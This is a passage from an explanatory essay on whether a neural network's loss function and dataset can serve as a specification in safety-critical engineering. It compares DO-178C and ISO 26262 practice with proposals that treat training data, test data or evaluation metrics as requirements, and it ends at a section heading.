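# Whether a training objective and dataset amount to a specification of a learned system

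## What does engineering assurance ask of a specification?

A specification is the set of requirements engineers use to judge whether an implementation is correct. Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill people, such as the software in airliner flight controls and car brakes. Its developers write a specification and then gather evidence that their program meets it.

To build a neural network, developers collect a dataset of examples, choose a loss function (a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones) and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until the loss on the examples is small. Nobody writes down what the internal numbers are for. Engineers disagree about whether the loss, the data and the architecture (the network's fixed structure, before training) together amount to a specification or leave out things a specification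 must supply. The dispute matters in practice because aviation regulators approve software largely on evidence that it meets its requirements. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) caution that existing certification standards may not be adequate for systems that use machine learning.

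### From requirements to code

Developers of civil aircraft software mostly follow DO-178C, guidance completed in 2011 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. They start from system requirements that other engineers have written and allocated to the software. They refine these into high-level requirements for what the software must do, and then into a software architecture and low-level requirements. A requirement is low-level if a programmer can write source code from it "without further information", a phrase that *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) quotes from the standard.

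An invented example, a warning that the landing gear is still up, shows the levels.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-4 | The aircraft shall warn the crew when it is about to land with its wheels up. |
| High-level requirement HLR-12 | The software shall sound the gear warning whenever height is below 500 feet, airspeed is below 150 knots and the gear is not down and locked. |
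| Low-level requirement LLR-31 | The function `gear_warning` shall take height in whole feet, airspeed in whole knots and the gear-lock signal (1 for locked). It shall return 1 if height < 500, airspeed < 150 and the signal is 0, and shall return 0 otherwise. |
| Source code | A few lines defining `gear_warning`, under a comment reading "LLR-31". |

Engineers verify the program by comparing each row with the row above it. A reviewer compares LLR-31 with HLR-12 and looks for any change of meaning. A tester runs the compiled program at 499 feet and 149 knots with the gear unlocked and expects a warning, then tries 500 feet and expects none. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to one kind of software test, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) sum up verification in the question "are we building the system right?" They want evidence that the software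 does everything intended and nothing unintended. They attach verification to every development step because they think it is impractical to add quality by testing a finished program.

Validation checks the requirements themselves, for example whether a warning at 500 feet leaves the crew time to lower the wheels. The program could pass every test against HLR-12 and still warn the crew too late.

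The labels in the table provide traceability, which means recorded links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a trace in source code as typically just a comment that an engineer adds by hand. Traces are useful largely because missing ones reveal mistakes. Suppose a programmer has copied in a line from an older aircraft's software that mutes the warning when the flaps are up. No requirement calls for that line, so whoever tries to label it discovers an unintended function. A requirement with no code linked to it suggests that somebody forgot to implement it.

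Engineers call a requirement derived if it arises during development and does not trace directly to a higher-level one. For example, the programmer of `gear_warning` has to decide what happens when the height sensor drops out, and might write a low-level requirement to reuse the last good reading for one second. Holloway explains in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that under DO-178C, developers must pass derived requirements back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. In this example, a one-second-old reading may be too out of date to rely on close to the ground.

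Engineers often draw the development process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through architecture to the design of single units, with code at the point. The right arm runs back up through tests of units, tests of the assembled software and tests against the software requirements, each opposite the level of description it checks. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows this V-model. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) identify an assumption in the left arm, that someone has fully specified each component's behavior so that engineers can verify each refinement against its specification. They argue that using a training set in place of a specification breaks this assumption because a training set is necessarily incomplete. The V shows dependencies, not the order of work. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a team working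 under DO-178C may write code first and requirements afterwards, as long as it can justify the finished whole.

Software that meets its requirements is not necessarily safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and finds that it depends on a safety process outside the document, in which engineers identify hazards and turn them into requirements. Software that meets those requirements is safe enough if they contain everything needed for safety, but developers who follow the guidance may well implement bad requirements correctly. The safety process also sets the assurance level, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E. Holloway counts 71 objectives for developers to satisfy at level A, 69 at level B and 63 at level C, while level E has none.

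### Four things a specification does

Aviation guidance and the philosophy of computer science use different terms for what a specification contributes to assurance, but most of it falls under four functions.

1. A specification states intent independently of the implementation. An engineer can write HLR-12 before any code exists and keep it after throwing the code away. Take the text away and only the device remains. The philosopher Peter Kroes saw the trouble with that, as the 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* recounts: if a device's function is whatever the device actually does, it can never malfunction.

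2. It covers every input in scope. HLR-12 settles what should happen at every combination of height, speed and gear position, including the many that nobody will ever test. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, a set of slides on DO-178C, lists among the marks of a good document that it defines responses for the whole range of valid input data. For a learned component, engineers call the stated range of conditions the operational design domain.

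3. It lets someone judge a given output right or wrong. Silence at 499 feet and 149 knots with the gear unlocked is an error, and a tester can establish that without opening the code. "The software shall warn the crew when appropriate" would not do, because two testers could disagree about the same silence.

4. It gives each part of the implementation a reason. Every line of `gear_warning` answers to LLR-31, so the copied line about the flaps stands out. Developers also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their requirement-based tests have run, partly to find lines with no such reason.

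Conventional software does not meet this standard perfectly. DO-178C expects requirements to be complete, but Holloway and Graydon could find no objective that requires developers to show directly that high-level or low-level requirements are complete, so they had to record completeness as an assumption. Written requirements leave cases out, as datasets do, and aviation relies on review and the safety process to catch the omissions. But a written requirement such as HLR-12 applies to inputs its author never thought about, whereas a list of examples needs a further rule to cover anything outside the list.

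The demand for a reason behind every part also varies with the stakes. Objectives about low-level requirements begin at level C, so a level D program can gain approval on its high-level requirements alone. Even for level C, Holloway and Graydon placed low-level requirements in the confidence argument, outside the main argument that the software is correct, and several DO-178C experts agreed. On that reading, knowing what each part is for gives more reason to believe a program is correct but is not part of the definition of correctness.

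The FAA has sponsored a more recent formulation, the Overarching Properties, as a possible alternative route to approval. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, sets out the three properties. Intent holds when the written record of wanted behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need. Correctness holds when the implementation matches that record under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity holds when any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact. This is milder than requiring a reason for every part, since a variable that nothing ever reads would pass, though the line that mutes the gear warning would still fail. Under either standard, someone must be able to tell which parts the record requires.

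### Specification and description

The same sentence can serve as a specification or a description, and readers can't tell which from its wording. By the test that the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner (2020) offers in *Computational Intention*, it is a specification if people change the artefact, rather than the text, when the two disagree.

Turner's example is the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does. Euclid's method finds it by repeated division: divide x by y, keep the remainder, put y in the place of x and the remainder in the place of y, and go on until the remainder is zero. For 12 and 18 the method gives 6. In a mathematics book the definition governs nothing beyond itself. Once a programmer adopts it as the specification of a program P, it yields a condition of correctness:

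$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z\;\; P(x,y,z)\rightarrow \mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z)$$

Here P(x, y, z) means that the program returns z when given x and y. If the condition fails, the programmer keeps the definition and repairs the program. Someone else might find the program on a scrap of paper, written in an unfamiliar programming language, run it on a few inputs and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition and the condition are the same, but the definition is now a theory of the program, so if an output disagrees with it, the finder revises the definition and leaves the program alone.

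The difference is clear when one of the inputs is 0. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 12 and 0 is 12. But Turner's program begins by computing the remainder of 12 divided by 0, which is an error in most programming languages. The programmer would call this a bug, while the finder of the scrap of paper would simply learn that the program does this. If both inputs are 0, the specification itself needs fixing, because every number divides both and there is no largest number.

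The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turner's account is an idealisation, since engineers revise a specification when physical law or cost rules it out, or when they find that it misrecords what the client wanted. Until they revise it, the specification has what Turner calls "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Turner also describes how a theory can become a specification. Requirements usually begin as a theory of what clients want, which developers test in interviews and revise, and at some point the parties agree to treat the theory as the rule. A text can therefore become a specification through a change in how people use it, even if its wording stays the same, and the same could in principle happen to a dataset.

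### How developers train a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Paul and colleagues study a hypothetical system in which cameras on an aircraft photograph the runway after touchdown, and a network uses the pictures to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The autopilot uses these estimates to steer. The distance estimate alone is enough to show how training works.

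The developers first choose an architecture, usually a stack of layers. The architecture fixes the number of layers and how they connect. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights, which make up most of the parameters, typically start as random numbers, so the first estimates are useless.

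Supervised training then needs labelled examples: pictures x₁ to xₙ, each with a measured distance yᵢ. Write θ for all the parameters together and h_θ(x) for the network's output on picture x. The loss ℓ for one example might be the square of the difference between output and label. Training tries to make the average loss over the dataset small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

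Suppose three pictures have true distances of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 metres, where negative means left of the line, and the network returns 2.5, −1.0 and 0.0. The squared errors are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the average loss is about 0.17. A network that is exact on two of the pictures and 0.71 metres out on the third also has an average loss of about 0.17, but the designer of an autopilot may well care which of the two networks it uses.

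The training program reduces the loss by gradient descent. It calculates the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. In practice, it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step and takes many thousands of steps.

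Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to compare versions of it, changing the architecture or the settings and retraining until the results satisfy them. They keep the test set for a single assessment at the end, because a set that has guided their choices no longer gives an impartial score. The term "validation" can mislead safety engineers, who use it to mean checking that a specification asks for the right thing. A score on a validation set measures only how well the network's outputs match the labels.

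*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other organisations, distinguishes three reasons a trained model can differ from the wanted function. The architecture may be unable to represent that function, whatever its parameters (approximation error). The training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best may differ from the best one the architecture allows (estimation error). Gradient descent may also stop short of the best fit (optimisation error). Together, these errors make up the difference between the trained model and a target function, which the white paper marks as unknown. HLR-12 gives the target function for the gear warning in full, while for the runway pictures the developers have samples of it, in the form of labels.

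Turner's test also applies to the labels. Suppose the network returns 0.0 for a picture labelled 0.5. If the developers train it further, they are using the label as the standard for the network's output. If they measure again, find that 0.0 was right and correct the label, they are judging both the output and the label by the real distance, and the label was a description of that distance that could be wrong.

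### Behaviour, internal design and production

People who argue over whether a network has a specification may disagree about what is being specified. One possibility is behaviour, meaning which outputs the finished system must give for which inputs. HLR-12 specifies behaviour, and so would a requirement that the runway network's estimate be within half a metre of the true distance on any paved runway in daylight.

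Engineering assurance also asks for a design specification, which sets out how the parts are to meet the requirements, and so what each part is for. LLR-31 does this for `gear_warning`. In a network, the architecture sets the number and order of the layers, but training determines what a particular weight contributes to the estimate, and no engineer has assigned that weight a function beforehand.

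The production process can have a specification too. A large share of DO-178C concerns plans, records, reviews and version control. In Holloway's first sorting of the 71 level A objectives, 21 seemed likely to bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 to bear on how much confidence anyone should have in that, and 14 to supply context. For a network, the counterpart is the training recipe: loss, data, architecture, learning algorithm, settings and random seeds. Aravantinos and Diehl want developers to record enough, down to the versions of software and hardware, to identify a single trained network. A team could do that, rerun the recipe and obtain exactly the same network without having written down the right output for any picture outside the dataset.

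## Who calls the data a specification, and what do they mean?

Safety engineers who want to use neural networks have proposed that data do part of what written requirements do for ordinary software. They differ over which data to use and which row of the gear-warning table it would replace. Some would replace the low-level requirements with the training set. Others would replace the high-level requirements with the test set, or use the whole dataset to supplement a written specification. Programmers have a looser version of the idea, in which the dataset replaces source code.

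### Training data as low-level requirements

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), Banks and Ashmore, two engineers at the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, call training data "an abstract form of the LLR" (low-level requirements).

Banks and Ashmore begin with the "4+1" principles, which summarise what software safety standards in different industries have in common. The first four are to identify safety requirements for the whole system, preserve their intent while breaking them down, demonstrate that the implementation satisfies them, and find and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the software introduces. The extra principle requires as much confidence in the software as its contribution to risk warrants. They think that current practice in machine learning can adequately satisfy only the first principle and the extra one. Developers cannot write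 out the exact behaviour as low-level requirements, so they cannot preserve the intent of the original requirements. Nor can they assure that behaviour through verification, or predict it well enough to search it for hazards. A monitor or an alternative controller might contain the software, but Banks and Ashmore warn that this could cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

Banks and Ashmore's proposal concerns the second principle, preserving intent. Under DO-178C, reviewers check low-level requirements in seven ways. The proposal lists nine properties of a training set that would achieve the same ends.

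| Check on low-level requirements | What should hold of the training data |
|---|---|
| They comply with the high-level requirements | There is enough data, and it covers both normal behaviour and faults |
| They are accurate and consistent | The data is correct in form and meaning, and consistent with itself |
| They are compatible with the target computer | The data is too |
| They are verifiable | The data is too |
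| They conform to standards | The data does too |
| They are traceable | The data relates to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| They are algorithmically correct | The data relates to that intent, is free of bias, and is correct in form and meaning |

Banks and Ashmore think this mapping suggests that the nine properties are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The table shows only that each old check has a counterpart. Data might need other checks that written requirements never did, and Banks and Ashmore mention a few candidates, such as where the data came from and how much processing it needed before training.

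Their example is a fictional unmanned aircraft that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. The usual undercarriage switch can't be used on such rough ground, so a network takes vertical and horizontal acceleration, laser-measured height and airspeed, and outputs one of four states: in the air, on approach, landing or landed. This description is a high-level requirement, written in words. In place of low-level requirements, the developers have recordings of a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in a range of conditions, and they use a generative model to produce more.

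Checking those recordings turns up engineering problems. On a very smooth landing in the wet, stray reflections may make the altimeter read high while the accelerometers register almost nothing, so a recording labelled "landing" looks like flight. If the available inputs cannot separate the two states, the developers may have to add a sensor. They also have to decide which faults to cover. Banks and Ashmore consider it reasonable to include landings in which the height reads 100 feet and every other sensor indicates a landing, but unreasonable to include landings in which three sensors fail at once. Where recordings are sparse, the operator may have to restrict the aircraft's use until someone collects more.

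Banks and Ashmore treat the data as low-level requirements because it determines the trained algorithm's behaviour. This reason is weak, since a compiler also helps determine what a program does and nobody treats a compiler as a requirement. By their own account, the behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the network's structure. The landing detector example supports their view better. Engineers can review the recordings against the high-level requirement before training starts and correct a wrong label, much as a reviewer would correct LLR-31 against HLR-12. Like a low-level requirement, the data can then be checked against the level above, and the level below can be checked against the data.

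A low-level requirement must also give a programmer enough information to write the code, and here the comparison is less convincing. A programmer can write `gear_warning` from LLR-31 alone. A developer with only the landing recordings would still have to choose an architecture and a learning algorithm, and different choices could give different answers for an unrecorded landing. The word "abstract" has to be read broadly to allow for this. Banks and Ashmore accept part of this objection. They concede that direct verification against the data may not be possible, and they describe the nine properties as a bare minimum for any assurance claim.

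Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, later made the same observation but counted it as a difficulty. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, lists among the hurdles to approval that intent emerges implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements. Banks and Ashmore would agree that the requirements are implicit in the training data, and they propose inspecting that data.

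### Test data as requirements, training data as design

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) assign different roles to training data and test data, using automated driving as their example. All three worked at Denso, a Japanese maker of car parts. They object to the usual practice of collecting one pool of pictures and splitting it into training and test sets. The test pictures then resemble the training pictures because both came from the same pool, but no one knows whether either set resembles what a car encounters on the road.

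They propose a different order of work, in which the customer and developer first agree on what the test data must contain, based on the conditions in which the car will drive. Someone then collects test pictures to match. The developers build a training set only after that, to produce a network that scores well on the test. The test data serves as the requirements specification and the training data as an indirect design specification.

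To show what agreeing on test data could involve, they sketch a table of driving conditions for a network that tells pedestrians from vehicles. Each condition has a share of the test data and its own confusion matrix, which is a grid showing how often the network may give each answer for each kind of object. In condensed form, the sketch looks like this:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians recognised as pedestrians | Vehicles recognised as vehicles |
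|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | Set in its own matrix | Set in its own matrix |
| Rainy, night | 10% | Set in its own matrix | Set in its own matrix |

The daytime figures allow fewer errors on pedestrians than on vehicles because many pedestrians are about in fine weather. Suppose the customer orders 10,000 test pictures, half showing one pedestrian and half showing one vehicle. Of these, 4,000 show a fine day, so the network may mistake up to 200 of the 2,000 pedestrians for vehicles and up to 400 of the 2,000 vehicles for pedestrians. On fine nights there are 1,500 of each, and the network may get up to 225 of each wrong.

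The table is an improvement on a single accuracy figure, which would hide all of this. It also lets the customer raise objections before any training. But it does not specify which 200 pedestrians the network may miss, and they could all be people carrying umbrellas. A customer who minded could add a row for umbrellas. That requirement would exist as text before it existed as pictures, as the four existing rows did. Much of the specifying in this scheme therefore happens in the description of the test data, which the pictures implement.

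Kuwajima and colleagues also write that machine learning models "lack design specifications", meaning specifications in the ordinary sense. This is consistent with their claim about training data. Every trained network lacks an ordinary design specification because training sets its parameters, a limitation they call essential and unavoidable. As a way of working within that limitation, they propose treating the training data as an indirect design specification. It is indirect because engineers influence the parameters by designing the data, without assigning a purpose to any of them. Like Aravantinos and Diehl, they also want developers to record the rest of the training recipe.

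They admit that this kind of design is in its infancy and that they know of no widely accepted process for designing training data. One rule of thumb is to collect more data when a network does well in training and badly in testing, but it doesn't help developers decide what to collect. The indirectness also makes changes harder to contain. A programmer could change the airspeed limit in the gear-warning example by editing one number in `gear_warning`, but to improve a network's performance in rain, developers add rainy pictures and retrain, which may change the whole network. Kuwajima and colleagues use an existing name for this, "Change Anything Change Everything", and attribute it to the missing design specification.

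They also examined how much the missing specifications matter to ordinary quality control. They took SQuaRE, an international series of standards for measuring software quality, and checked 366 of the quantities it uses against four deficits of learned models: no requirements specification, no design specification, little robustness and little transparency. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused problems, but these involve some quantities that safety engineers would not want to lose. Without a requirements specification, for instance, nobody can count the incorrect functions, because nobody can say precisely which pedestrians the function covers. They use the test data to try to make such a count possible again.

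Six years later, the committee drafting a joint American and European standard for machine learning in aviation took a similar view of design. Its slides on the draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the low-level design as something the machine develops, with no direct trace to functional needs. This is hard to reconcile with calling training data the low-level requirements, unless "abstract" is again read very broadly.

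### The dataset as part of a written specification

The white paper by Delseny and colleagues came from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable machine learning. The workgroup turned to the dataset because dictionary definitions could not specify what a system should recognise. Suppose a specification requires a car to detect pedestrians. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. The engineers could write "person" instead, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and each new definition only replaces one word with another without giving a rule for sorting pictures.

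Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that every definition outside mathematics has this problem. HLR-12, for example, depends on somebody knowing what "locked" means. They argue that the problem is worse for a camera because the concept in the requirement is further from the pixels the system receives. An engineer can connect "locked" to a switch that reads 0 or 1, but nobody can do that for "pedestrian", or for "runway sign" in a network that reads airport signs. A few thousand labelled pictures, including some of people in wheelchairs, could narrow the meaning where more words would not.

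They conclude from this that the dataset is one part of the system specification. It complements the written items, and for some functions it may be the only way to specify the desired behaviour. Their second reason for treating it as part of the specification is that a dataset can introduce behaviour nobody expected, so engineers should hold it to the same standards as other specification items, including correctness, completeness and consistency. On this view, the main purpose of calling the data a specification is to impose duties on the people who assemble it.

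One challenge the workgroup lists is how engineers might identify behaviour that appeared during training, so that they can complete the specification, and how they might accept or reject the addition. Suppose the pedestrian detector turns out to recognise people on scooters, which no requirement mentions. If the engineers add scooters to the specification because the network already detects them, the network has determined the text instead of the text governing the network, so the new line is a description by Turner's test. It becomes a specification only once they decide to hold the next network to it. The workgroup leaves open when this loop of training and rewriting should stop.

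Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), working in a related French programme, Confiance.ai, went further in one respect. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, they suggest that the detailed requirements for a learned component could include the model's structure, parameters and hyperparameters (the settings of the training process) as well as the data. This is plausible for the structure and the settings, since a developer can follow or break an instruction like "use twelve layers". But if "parameters" includes the weights produced by training, the network becomes its own requirement, and Kroes's objection that it can never malfunction applies.

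### A requirements document for the dataset

If the dataset is part of the specification, someone has to check it against a standard. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) wrote such a standard for a network that reads railway signals from a camera on a train. Their employers included Safran, Thales, Continental and the French railway SNCF, and several of the group also contributed to the DEEL white paper. The stakes in their example are high, since they put railway signalling at roughly the equivalent of level A in aviation.

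They describe the dataset as an explicit or "enumerated" version of the intended function, or of part of it. A conventional requirement might be "report the state of the signal in the picture", whereas the dataset lists pictures with the state the system should report for each. They allow that the dataset may even be the complete specification when input and output pairs are the only way to express the behaviour. Earlier in the same paper, however, they compare machine-learning data to the binary code of a classical system, because the data carries the logic of the behaviour. Binary code is at the opposite end of the development chain from a high-level specification. They qualify both comparisons with "to some extent", but the contrast between them suggests that the terminology is unsettled.

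Their practical scheme consists of three documents and does not depend on settling that question. A Dataset Definition Standard collects about 50 recommendations that apply to any project. A Dataset Requirement Specification states what one particular dataset must contain. A Dataset Verification Plan gives a procedure for checking each of those requirements. The team must write this plan before creating the dataset, because a check may need information recorded along with the pictures.

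The Dataset Requirement Specification asks for three properties that engineers already expect of requirements:

- Validity means that every pair in the dataset complies with the specification of the function, so someone must check each label before training.
- Completeness means that the dataset represents all the conditions the train will foreseeably meet.
- Innocuity means that the dataset specifies nothing besides the intended function, or that the team can show any extra function to be harmless.

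Picard and colleagues spend most of their effort on completeness. SNCF might require the system to work day and night, and engineers would translate that into a range of light levels. Nobody would think to list the phase of the moon. Train drivers know from experience that speed affects how well they can read a signal, so speed goes on the list, although it may matter much less to a network. Temperature might affect the network's reading of a signal even though it hardly affects a driver's. To avoid relying on human intuition, Picard and colleagues follow the light from the signal to the sensor and ask what could alter the image on the way. This adds rain, camera vibration, and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the image.

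Some of the resulting requirements are easy to test. Low sun causes glare and long shadows, so the dataset needs the right mixture of sun heights. A short program calculates the sun's height from each picture's time and position, counts the pictures in each band and compares the counts with the requirement. The dataset fails if any band is off by more than 10%, and the team would then take more pictures. By Turner's test, the requirements document is therefore clearly the specification, and the dataset is an artefact in relation to it.

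Their paper gives no such procedure for innocuity, and it is hard to imagine one as simple. Suppose that, by accident, nearly all the red signals in the dataset were photographed at dusk. Every label is correct, yet the dataset also fits the rule that dusk means red. A reviewer can look for surplus functions in a program by reading it line by line, but to find this rule in the dataset, the reviewer would first have to think of the time of day and then count how many of the dusk photographs show red signals.

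Two papers from 2025 also try to make dataset requirements more systematic. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a workflow for deriving data requirements from experts' causal knowledge of the application, and reports that specifying training data remains an open challenge. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) focuses on annotation, the work of attaching labels. Both assume that people should write requirements for the data. NASA (2023) considered the reverse, asking in a set of slides whether engineers could extract an "actionable specification" from a dataset, with functional requirements, safety requirements and assumptions about the environment. If that is still a question, the dataset does not yet contain these requirements and assumptions in a form that engineers can use.

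### Data as source code, evaluation as specification

Outside safety engineering, the best-known version of the claim is Software 2.0, a term the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy introduced in a 2017 essay. Software 1.0 is the code that people write, while Software 2.0 consists of neural networks, in particular their weights. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy said that developers adjust the datasets and run an optimiser to create these weights, rather than writing them directly.

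As a claim about where programmers spend their effort, this is hard to dispute. A developer who wants the runway network to cope with wet tarmac will look for pictures of wet tarmac. Training then resembles compilation, in which a machine turns something people can edit into something they cannot read. But under DO-178C, engineers judge source code against a specification. If the dataset has become the source code, Software 2.0 by itself does not answer the question of what the dataset should be judged against.

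Karpathy has since put more weight on the objective. In a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Karpathy describes developers as specifying objectives, such as classification accuracy or a reward function, and then searching the space of programs for a network that does well on them. In his account, the best predictor of success is whether a task is verifiable, meaning that a machine can attempt it many times and receive a score each time. Developers can then use the objective to check a network as a tester uses HLR-12, but only for what the score measures.

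Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, makes the separation explicit. Training data is an input to the process that generates a model, along with the settings, and has no standing as a specification. The specification S consists of an evaluation dataset, a set of metrics mⱼ and a threshold τⱼ for each metric. Write c for a complete system, including its code, data and model, and B(c) for its behaviour. The acceptable systems are those that meet every threshold:

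$$\mathcal{A}(S)=\{\,c : m_j(B(c),D_{\mathrm{eval}})\preceq\tau_j \ \text{for all } j\,\}$$

The symbol ⪯ means "at least as good as", since some metrics should be high and others low. For the runway network, the evaluation set might hold 2,000 labelled pictures, with a rule that no more than 1% of the estimates may be off by more than half a metre. Any network with 20 or fewer such errors is acceptable, however its developers trained it. The requirement is independent of how the system is built, as engineers want a specification to be. A team could discard the network, the training data and the architecture and still know what the replacement must achieve.

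Alenezi also requires that the chance of accepting a system outside the acceptable set be no more than some small number δ. If a network always gives the same answer to the same picture, its errors on 2,000 fixed pictures can simply be counted, so there is no probability to estimate. The condition makes sense if the pictures represent a much larger population of landings. But then the requirement that matters is about the population, and the evaluation set provides evidence that a network meets it. Alenezi comes close to this view when he asks developers to keep revising the evaluation data as the world changes, since revising the data requires a standard outside it.

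### Which function each role could serve

The table compares these positions on the four functions of a specification: stating intent independently, covering every input in scope, letting someone judge an output, and giving a reason for each part.

| Source | Training data | Test or evaluation data | Trained model | Functions the data could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and Ashmore | Abstract low-level requirements | No separate role | Implementation | Intent; judging recorded cases |
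| Kuwajima and colleagues | Indirect design specification | Requirements specification | Implementation with no design specification | Intent; judging test cases; coverage of listed conditions |
| Delseny and colleagues | Part of the system specification | No separate role as specification | Implementation that may add behaviour | Intent where words run out |
| Picard and colleagues | Enumerated version of the function | Same, under the same dataset requirements | Implementation | Judging listed cases; the dataset's own requirements add coverage of conditions |
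| Mattioli and colleagues | Detailed requirements | Means of finding gaps in behaviour | Its structure and parameters also count as detailed requirements | Intent; judging listed cases |
| Karpathy | What developers edit in place of code | No separate role | The code | None without a separate objective |
| Alenezi | Input to production | Specification, with metrics and thresholds | Candidate for acceptance | Intent; judging the system as a whole |

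Data comes closest to being a specification in the sense of a statement of intent. The labelled pictures are independent of any one network, so developers can delete a network, keep the pictures, and use them to judge whether the next network is wrong. This independence is weaker if the test pictures come from the same pool as the training pictures, because anything the developers forgot to include, such as wheelchairs, will be missing from both.

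Coverage comes almost entirely from written descriptions, because the pictures are open to Salay and Czarnecki's objection that a training set is necessarily incomplete. Kuwajima and colleagues and Picard and colleagues both use a written description of the conditions for coverage, but this determines only which situations the data must include, and the right answer for a new picture still depends on what "pedestrian" means.

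We can check a network's output for one picture in the dataset against that picture's label, and its overall performance against a threshold, such as a 90% target. An accident investigator may need to know whether the network was wrong to report a vehicle when a particular person was pushing a bicycle across a particular road. The 90% target doesn't determine that, and the scene has no label until somebody looks at the footage and decides on one.

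None of the proposals lets a developer justify each part of the network by a requirement, as LLR-31 justifies each line of `gear_warning`. Designing the training data comes closest. A developer can trace the choice to include 3,000 pictures taken at night to a requirement about night driving, but cannot trace any particular weight to that requirement.

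## Can a set of examples do the work of a specification?

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write that "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." They went through the software part of ISO 26262 and considered what developers of a learned component could still do under each requirement. They give several reasons for rejecting training sets as specifications, some much stronger than others.

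### Finite sets and rare dangers

A training set is finite, whereas a specification can cover an infinite set of inputs. This difference doesn't matter when there are few possible inputs, because examples can cover them all. HLR-12 depends on three yes-or-no conditions (below 500 feet, below 150 knots, gear not locked), so an engineer could replace it with a table of eight examples, one for each combination, and the table would be as good a requirement as the sentence. But any dataset of camera images contains almost none of the possible ones, since there are more than 10^24,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades.

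Developers need a rule that extends the examples to all the other pictures, and the examples don't supply it. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, illustrate this with samples from a sine curve. An engineer who has only the samples assumes a straight line and adjusts its slope and height until it fits them closely. But no straight line can match the whole curve, so the fit fails elsewhere. The architecture and the learning algorithm do supply a rule, since a trained network returns some output for every picture, but then the data is only one part of the standard. Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts maker Bosch, accept that sample data serves as "a partial specification".

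Salay and Czarnecki add that a training set may not be representative, and that even a representative one may contain few of the cases that matter most for safety, because these are often rare. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 100,000 camera pictures. A random sample of 50,000 pictures has about a 61% chance of containing no such picture. If the sample contains one, a network that gets only that picture wrong is still 99.998% accurate on the sample.

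Salay and Czarnecki recommend deliberately collecting more of these pictures, so that datasets include more high-risk inputs and networks make fewer errors on them. This is a good way to address rarity, but developers have to list a danger, such as "children emerging from behind vehicles", before they can photograph it, so any danger missing from the list stays rare in the data. The enriched dataset also no longer has the proportions of real traffic, and developers must correct for that when estimating how often the network will fail on the road.

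Streets also change after a dataset's photographs are taken. When the shape of winter coats changes, the dataset might need revision, but a written requirement to detect pedestrians would not.

### Fitting and checking

Training adjusts a network to agree with its training labels, so that agreement is weak evidence that the network is right. Salay and Czarnecki describe a trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, and they conclude that training can't count as verification. Similarly, if a programmer altered `gear_warning` at random until it passed a list of tests, passing those tests would be weak evidence that it was correct.

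A test set that developers keep out of training answers this objection well but raises another problem. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failure in a software test as serious and requiring careful assessment. Developers of ordinary software can fix every error they find on known inputs, but a trained network usually gets some of its test pictures wrong. Most networks would therefore fail to meet the test set if it were a specification in the ordinary sense.

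Developers get round this by setting a pass mark, such as 99%. But the pass mark isn't in the pictures, so somebody has to choose it.

### How many safety methods need a specification?

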